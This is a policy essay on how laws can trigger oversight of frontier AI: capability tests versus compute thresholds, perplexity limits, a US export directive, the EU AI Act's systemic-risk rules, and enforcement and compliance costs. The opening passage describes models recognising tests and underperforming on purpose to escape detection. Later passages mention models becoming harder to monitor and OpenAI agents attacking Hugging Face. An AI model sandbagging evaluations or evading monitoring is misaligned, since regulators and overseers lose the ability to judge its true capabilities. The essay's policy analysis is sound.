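Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting this awareness to increase. In the example above, if a third of the 9 dangerous models that the test would normally catch did badly on purpose, it would catch only 6 of the 10. But a model can't fake breaking into a network, so a success on a well-run range is much better evidence than a failure. The law should treat a failure as reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. That may require training the model further to draw out hidden abilities, which testers can do only with deep access to it.

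The objection about timing is hardest to answer for the leading developers' newest models. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it, but published the results only on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. A law could require tests during training and a waiting period before release. But there would still be no test for a capability nobody has thought of, and Zero Energy took almost as long to build as recent hacking capabilities took to reach open-weight models.

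The delay matters much less for developers behind the frontier. The leading companies had the same hacking capability 18 months before the start-up did, so a regulator would have had time to build and check a test for it. A capability trigger is therefore weakest for the newest dangers at the leading companies and strongest for developers not covered by rules based on size and compute.

### Perplexity as a single yardstick

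Some leading developers have been looking for a measure that gives earlier warning than a dangerous-capability test. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, its average *loss* is the mean of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = *e*^loss.

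The loss is also called log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a perplexity of 2.5 for GPT-4, or a loss of about 0.91. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

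Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor models well enough to meet a stated milestone. Perplexity is a better measure than training compute because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Developers can measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning begins.

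The limits could arrive quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 per year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, largely because it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against about 0.90, but scored only 137,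 according to a Chinese summary of Anthropic's figures (极客慢生活, 2026, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*). A limit between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Companies could respond to a limit on perplexity by doing more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models. If leading developers' models behave similarly, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A law that covered only models below a fixed perplexity would also go out of date, as compute thresholds do.

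Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. The company that divides the passage into 1,250 tokens would report a loss per token of 0.80, while the one that divides it into 1,450 would report 0.69, which is inside the range that worries Pachocki. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this.

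Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens, so its perplexity is infinite even if it is extremely capable. They say auditors would probably notice such crude tricks but might miss subtler ones. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then improve their models very suddenly when someone lifted it, broke it or stole the methods. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and could lead to a stricter standard.

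In a law about specific dangers, perplexity would work better as an early warning than as the trigger. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability emerge as a by-product of general improvement, so a large fall in loss is a good reason to test for hacking ability. But OpenAI measured its published losses on its own code, and loss on code would be an odd basis for deciding whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

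### Washington acts without a published test

In June 2026 the Trump administration used both voluntary and compulsory approaches. An executive order provided for voluntary review of frontier models, through which the government could learn what a model can do only if the developer cooperated. By November, Sam Altman was also citing the White House Accords in a post. Under the Accords, laboratories had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the post.

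On 12 June, an export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, as *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports. The directive even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls normally require a licence, and American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

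Anthropic complied but disputed the security concerns, according to *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026). Its leaders met White House officials the following Monday. *Anthropic Still at Odds With White House Over Claude Fable 5* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the two sides still disagreed about the risk afterwards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, following what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

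The choice of models suggests that officials were worried about a capability. They restricted Anthropic's two top models rather than everything it sold, and Mitchell says the White House considered Fable 5 powerful enough to need the controls. But the directive applied to only one company, and Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the government never explained it. The restrictions also came after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That sequence is reason to suspect, though not proof, that the company's poor relations with the government played a part.

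A capability rule should treat equally dangerous models the same way, whichever company made them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, but Mythos 5 was a later model, so that comparison can't show whether the government singled Anthropic out. With a published threshold and test, Anthropic could have disputed the measurement, and OpenAI could have checked whether its next model would face the same controls.

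## The European Union's systemic-risk designation

The European Union has written a capability trigger into law, though it relies on training compute to apply the trigger. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, mostly regulates how people use AI, for example in hiring or policing. A separate chapter covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market, called its *provider*, has some basic duties, and heavier ones if the model has *systemic risk*.

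### A capability definition with a compute test

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

*Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Although this legal standard compares a model with the best ones, the working test is how much compute was used to train it. The duties fall on the provider, whatever its size, so a ten-person company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP has the same statutory duties as OpenAI.

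Because compute only creates a presumption, a model below the threshold can also qualify. Kimi K2.5 is below it, yet matched Grok 4's general score. If a model like that matched the best models of its time, its provider would have to notify the Commission without waiting for a decision. But the Act specifies no benchmark or score for deciding this, so a provider that preferred not to notify could easily persuade itself that its model fell just short.

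The presumption is much harder to dispute, and the recital counts compute broadly, including what a developer uses for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, generating answers took about three-quarters of the compute. If all of a developer's training worked this way, counting that share would raise a reported 3×10^24 FLOP to 1.3×10^25, above the threshold.

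The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. They describe two methods for estimating compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. These methods correspond to the two calculations used earlier for Meta's models.

### From notification to designation

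A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A company usually learns this from its own plans before training starts. Meta's cluster in the earlier example would have passed 10^25 FLOP about 18 days into its 69-day run. If Meta had settled its plans on the day training began, its notice would have been due on day 14, when most of the training remained.

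In its notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. A provider might make this argument if a training run went badly and produced a weak model. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if its evidence is insufficient, the Commission must reject the argument and keep the model in the systemic-risk category.

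The Commission can designate a model if the provider should have notified it and didn't. It can also designate one on its own initiative, or after a *qualified alert* from the Act's scientific panel. In August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that this panel of 60 independent experts had recently held its first meeting, so the alert system is very new.

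In making these designations, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output a model handles. Later criteria cover benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

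*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines reach. Reach is a reasonable guide to how widely a fault in the model would spread, but a poor guide to the risk of hacking, since a model with ten criminal users could do more damage than an office assistant with a million ordinary ones. None of the Annex XIII criteria mentions a particular danger. The Commission could count a hacking test as an evaluation of a model's capabilities, but it would have to fit the result into a general judgement about how advanced or influential the model is.

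A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, though it can leave out trade secrets.

### Whether an old danger stays in the category

Since the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, a model can stop counting as having high-impact capabilities without changing. In hacking, the leading models first finished The Last Ones in April 2026 and solved the much harder Zero Energy in November. A new model that could finish only The Last Ones would now be well behind the frontier, but it would be as dangerous to a real company with weak defences as it would have been in April.

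The Act's definition of systemic risk makes this harder to fix. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes it as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Taken literally, the definition excludes even a severe danger once many ordinary models can help with the attack, because the danger is then no longer specific to high-impact capabilities.

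The recital supports a more protective reading. It allows the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities are "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold", which could mean whatever 10^25 FLOP bought when the Act came into force. If training methods improve 2.5-fold a year, a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP can do what took 10^25 about

ln 5 / ln 2.5 = 1.76 years

earlier. On this reading, a model with the compute of the start-up's in Case 2 would have reached the August 2024 standard by about May 2026.

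The European Commission seems to favour a category that changes as models advance. In published answers about the Act, it wrote that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". It could do so by adjusting the number or adding other thresholds.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make a change necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading developers.

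Raising the compute threshold would make the presumption fit the definition better. By Sacks's figure, the presumption covers models trained with a hundredth of the compute that the leading developers use, and many of those models can't be among the most advanced. But if the threshold rose to 10^26, the foreign laboratory in Case 3 would lose its presumed status even though its model would be just as dangerous.

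For now, the Act's fixed compute threshold keeps older models covered, even though its definition shifts as the most advanced models improve. A provider might try to use the rebuttal procedure to argue that its model has fallen behind. The Commission would have good reason to refuse, because the Act allows rebuttals only "exceptionally" and almost every provider could eventually make that argument.

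### What a systemic-risk provider has to do

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on. According to the European Commission, these risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over a model.

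These duties are broad, and the Commission relies on a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the details. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of systemic-risk models. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that defines risk levels by what a model can do and explains what safeguards each level will require. Around the time of release, the company sends a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. In effect, a model comes under the rules because of its compute, and its measured capabilities then determine which safeguards it needs, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. The main weakness is that companies choose their own levels. Two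 companies with equally dangerous models could decide they need different safeguards, and the AI Office would have to show that one of them was wrong.

The Code also regulates how a company is run. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking that the arrangement works. The people assigned these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover this kind of conduct, but in the EU a single model's compute can trigger these requirements, regardless of the company's spending.

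Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that in 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed the Code and are carrying it out.

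### People who change somebody else's model

The American laws leave it unclear whether an app maker becomes a frontier developer by making a small change to a huge model. The Commission's guidelines are much clearer that a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's indicator of such a difference is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

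For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $13 million. The app maker in Case 4 used less than a ten-thousandth of that. Someone modifying Kimi K2.5 would reach the one-third threshold at about 1.9×10^24 FLOP, which the start-up in Case 2 could just afford. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

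Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines replace the original figure with 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. This can lower the amount of compute a modifier can use before becoming a provider. For Grok 4, with its estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would fall from about 1.7×10^26 FLOP to 3.3×10^24, a fiftieth as much.

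The one-third test spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but it misses important changes that use little compute. DeepSeek's distillation took about 5×10^21 FLOP, by the earlier estimate. That would exceed a third of the original model's compute only if the original model had used less than 1.5×10^22 FLOP. Under the guidelines, a model normally needs at least 10^23 FLOP to count as general-purpose. A change as effective as DeepSeek's could therefore never meet the one-third test if it were made to an ordinary general-purpose model.

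The figure is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification is significant. Removing a model's safeguards against hacking would be a strong example, because it could greatly increase the systemic risk with very little compute. But that decision would go against the Commission's assurance that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties, and the Commission would first have to find whoever made the modification.

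### Open-source models

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the basic duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on their models, and providers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. PPC Land adds that a provider can lose the exemption by making money from the model, for instance by charging commercial users for a licence.

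The open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. Their providers must meet all the basic duties, and Article 55 applies as it would to a model behind a paid service. This makes sense because the exemption rests mainly on transparency. People can learn a lot about a model from its published weights and documentation, but these don't show whether it can help with a cyberattack, and anyone who finds out that it can already has a copy.

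### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the systemic-risk definition, the 10^25 threshold and the designation procedure unchanged. It postponed duties for some high-risk uses of AI and banned "nudification" apps. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When evaluating a model, officials can ask for access to its source code and appoint independent experts, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). They will need the experts'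 help, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dozens of companies, which the Commission didn't name, had received requests by the start of September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* reports that the Commission left some providers out of the requests because it had already been in close contact with them.

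Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, so the AI Office evidently has a working idea of which providers belong in the category. The public lacks this information because, as of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published the list that Article 52 requires, and the notifications it receives are private. The Commission also appears not to have announced any designation of a model below the threshold or any proposal to change the threshold, so its power to designate models for equivalent capabilities remains largely unused.

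The Commission has been more active about incidents. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In one of the year's incidents, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

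Uuk also describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Their complaint also applies to the threshold that triggers those duties, because a provider whose model is close to 10^25 FLOP calculates for itself whether it has to notify the Commission. The Commission could check that calculation against hardware records, but only if it already had a reason to ask for them.

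### The four cases under the AI Act

| Case | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Large developer, 5×10^26 FLOP | Yes | Presumed |
| 2. Start-up, 2×10^24 FLOP | Yes, if the model is general-purpose | Only if the Commission designates the model |
| 3. Foreign laboratory, 3×10^25 FLOP, free weights | Yes, without the open-source exemption | Presumed |
| 4. App maker, 10^21 FLOP for the alteration | No | No |

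The AI Act covers the large developer as soon as it offers its model in the EU. Coverage is less certain if the developer only uses the model internally, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the market. IAPP notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could have a dangerous hacking model for months before releasing it. The FRONTIER Act would address this better, because its reporting duties for large developers extend to internal use.

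The AI Act is at its strongest in the case of the foreign laboratory. Its rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based and even if the model is free. No American law discussed so far covers this laboratory, but the AI Act requires it to test its model, reduce the risks and appoint a representative in the EU. If the laboratory clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, the guidelines shift the provider's duties to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there. That company might have $1 million and no access to the training records, so it would have trouble complying.

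The app maker has no provider duties under this chapter, although other parts of the Act may apply if it sells its product for a high-risk use. If it modified the laboratory's model, the laboratory remains the provider of the original, and nobody has to test the modified version as a new systemic-risk model.

The start-up is more likely to attract notice in the European Union than in the United States. It used 20 times the 10^23 FLOP of compute that the guidelines treat as a sign of a general-purpose model, so it probably has to keep documentation that the AI Office can demand. But it doesn't have to test for hacking ability. If it built a program that could do little besides hacking, even the basic duties wouldn't apply.

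To go further, the Commission would have to hear about the danger, perhaps from the scientific panel, an employee using the AI Office's whistleblower tool or a company that had built on the model. It would then have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those in Article 51. The start-up could reply that the leading developers' models had the same hacking ability 18 months ago and have since far surpassed it, which is a strong argument if the bar for the category rises as the leading models improve. The Commission would do better to rely on the recital and compare the model with those that could be trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

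Even if the Commission won, its decision would cover only one provider's model. If 20 other start-ups reached the same capability, it would need 20 more decisions.

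## What enforcement and compliance cost as more developers are covered

The start-up in Case 2 falls outside nearly every law described so far, and the obvious remedy is to widen the law to cover it. California may try this. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Someone would then have to check all those companies, and the companies would have to pay for the tests.

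### Sixteen reviews a year

Suppose an agency has twenty reviewers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews, and a full review of one developer takes 2,000 hours. Their combined 32,000 hours are enough for 16 reviews a year. If the law covers eight leading developers, the agency can review each of them twice a year. If it covers 400 developers and the agency picks at random, each developer has a 4% chance of a review in any year.

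A developer that cares only about money will break the law if the saving is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If evasion saves $2 million and the chance is 4%, the fine has to exceed

$2 million ÷ 0.04 = $50 million.

The start-up spends $30 million a year in total, so it could not pay the fine. Raising the fine further would not help, because the fine would already bankrupt the company. If the most it could pay is $10 million, the agency would need a 20% chance of catching it, which takes 80 reviews a year and 100 reviewers.

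Existing fines are even lower. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than the $2 million saving, so one such fine would not deter this developer even if the state were certain to catch it. The European Union's fine of €15 million, about $18 million, would be enough if the AI Office reviewed 11% of the 400 developers each year. That would require 45 reviews, almost three times as many as twenty reviewers can do. The start-up might also struggle to pay that fine.

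The example assumes that every review finds the violation, that nobody else reports it, and that only the fine deters the developer. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Yearly chance of getting caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $50 million |
| Reviews find only half of violations | 2% | $100 million |
| The agency has 40 reviewers | 8% | $25 million |
| A review takes 200 hours | 40% | $5 million |
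| Evasion saves $200,000 | 4% | $5 million |
| Whistleblowers and customers separately expose 10% of violators | 13.6% | $14.7 million |

Hiring is the most expensive change here, and doubling the staff only halves the necessary fine. The length of a review and the saving from evasion matter much more, and the figures assumed for both are probably too high for a small developer. A start-up that skips a $200,000 test saves only that amount, not $2 million. A company with one model and forty employees also shouldn't take 2,000 hours to review, although a shorter review will miss more violations. If a 200-hour review found only a quarter of violations, the chance of getting caught would be 10%, and the fine needed to offset a $2 million saving would be $20 million.

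Whistleblowers add more deterrence than another twenty reviewers would, and they cost the state very little. But a start-up with a dozen loyal employees may not have a whistleblower.

### What regulators have in 2026

The EU has the largest dedicated staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 people, by the Commission's own count. More than 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people combined, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027.

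If all 71 staff did nothing but full reviews, they could complete 57 a year. That would be plenty for the handful of companies at the frontier, but rather few for the dozens that received information requests in August. Staff also write guidance and answer questions, so the real number is lower. According to Lawfare, a report by the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

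The AI Office has had trouble competing for experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had €46.5 million, while Britain's AISI began with £100 million, and that at least two of the office's staff had moved to AISI that year. By autumn 2026 the shortage had become a political issue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act.

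California's numbers are much smaller. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on eight positions and outside consultants for SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. That estimate came before a September 2025 amendment moved some of the work by sending incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. For another bill, SB 69, the department expected to need $7 million a year for 28 positions, according to the California Legislature. Both estimates come to $250,000 per position. At that rate, the twenty reviewers in the example would cost $5 million a year, and reviewing all 400 developers twice a year would take 1,000 reviewers and cost $250 million.

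The Office of Emergency Services is much larger, with 1,914 positions and $3 billion in the governor's 2026–27 budget, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). But $2.4 billion of that is for grants and special programmes, and much of the rest goes on disasters and the emergency telephone system. These totals don't show how many of its staff have the expertise to read a safety report from an AI company.

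Michael Chen, who joined the office from Oxford, helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. It argues that California's early decisions about whom to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape the state's work for years. It also calls for the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

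Sorting reports could take most of a small agency's time. If 400 developers each sent five reports a year and each report took ten hours to assess, the work would take 20,000 hours, or over 60% of the twenty reviewers' time. With eight developers, it would take 400 hours.

Checking is the weak half of the bargain so far. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wanted a stronger federal law, so it had a reason to dwell on the gaps, but it seems right about this one. Without systematic checks, the 4% chance of a review in the example would fall to roughly zero.

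New York has given the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office will have power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department has long supervised banks and insurers, which should help it examine how companies behave, but it will need to hire people who understand AI models.

Most of the federal government's technical skill is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests models but cannot impose penalties. Sources disagree about its budget. A letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gives $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million, with a request for $28 million in 2027, and the think tank IFP gives $15 million. At California's cost per position, $11 million would pay for 44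 people, with nothing left for computers. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would hand most of the work to others. It creates the new Under Secretary's office in one line of its definitions, authorises no money for it, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only narrow fees. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the usual scale. Critics expect the office to be unprepared and underpowered, and the timetable supports that view. The Under Secretary, whose post doesn't exist yet, would have the same 180 days to write the licensing rules, write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and set up a confidential system for incident reports. Congress could still fund the office in an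 ordinary spending bill, but the Act doesn't require it to.

Fees could pay for a regulator of large companies, but a regulator of many small developers would need taxpayers' money or much cheaper reviews. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) examines a proposed ballot measure that would create a California AI safety commission, and estimates its cost at tens of millions of dollars a year. Covered companies would pay fees of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A company earning $10 billion in the state could owe $50 million, which might fund the whole commission. A start-up earning $5 million would owe at most $25,000, while a full review of it would cost $312,500 at California's cost per staff position.

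### What a developer pays

A developer's bill has a fixed part, which it pays once a year however many models it builds, and a part that grows with each model. For *n* models it is

cost = *F* + *n* × *v*.

Suppose the fixed part *F* is $500,000, covering $100,000 for lawyers, $150,000 for writing and maintaining a safety framework, and $250,000 for an annual audit. Let *v* be $200,000, the cost of the dangerous-capability test used earlier. These figures are invented, and the third developer below is a new one.

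| Developer | Yearly spending | Models a year | Bill | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer (Case 1) | $20 billion | 10 | $2.5 million | 0.01% |
| Start-up (Case 2) | $30 million | 1 | $700,000 | 2.3% |
| Small laboratory | $2 million | 1 | $700,000 | 35% |

The large developer's framework and audit would surely cost more than the start-up's. But even if its fixed costs were twenty times higher, its bill would be only 0.06% of its spending.

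Fixed costs make up 71% of the start-up's bill and 20% of the large developer's. If an equally good test cost $20,000 instead of $200,000, the large developer's bill would fall by 72% and the start-up's by only 26%. Small developers would therefore gain more from a shorter framework and a lighter audit than from cheaper testing, the remedy that people in AI tend to propose.

Few estimates exist, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. The best-known dispute concerned the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, a different part of the law. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission, put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation then warned that a small business could pay about €400,000 to comply for a single high-risk system. That figure adds one year's maintenance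 to the top of the setup range. These are all fixed costs, and a company that already had a quality management system would avoid most of them. The Center belongs to a think tank that technology companies help to fund, and the Commission wanted its proposal to look affordable.

The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives one recent price for frontier work. It reports that METR, an independent evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model while investigating the attack on Hugging Face. That is a fifth of what the start-up in Case 2 spent on training compute, though investigating a major incident takes much more work than a routine test. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator that depends on free access from the company it is investigating is hardly independent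 of that company, even if its staff are honest.

At the other extreme, AISI's runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total at the median price, not counting the months of work on the network. Anyone who quotes a price for an evaluation should say whether it includes building the test.

### Evidence from privacy law and pathogen laboratories

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every business that handles personal data, so its regulators have long faced the problem that the 400 developers pose, on a far larger scale. Ireland's regulator oversees many of the big American technology companies. Euronews (2025) reports that it received 11,091 new cases, resolved 10,510 and had 251 staff after a year of rapid hiring. If every employee had spent 1,600 hours solely on cases, each resolved case would have had about 38 hours. The regulator copes by spending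 very little time on most cases. Its €652 million in fines came from penalties on LinkedIn and Meta. A law that covers everybody may still mainly punish the companies that a law for large firms would have covered.

Two studies of the GDPR suggest how such a law affects small businesses. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new ones fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% shortly after the law took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated.

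Fixed costs work the same way in AI, so a broad law with heavy duties would probably reduce the number of small developers too. The effect may be smaller, though, because the GDPR applies even to an ordinary torch app with an advertising tracker, while a capability trigger with a cheap first test would require nothing further from the great majority of small developers. Some of the apps lost under the GDPR were also not worth keeping, since they existed mainly to collect data.

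Regulators find GDPR violations through complaints from people whose data has been misused. This method works less well for dangerous AI capabilities, because nobody complains that a start-up's model can break into a power company until it has done so. The closest substitute is reports from the developer's employees and from businesses that build on its model.

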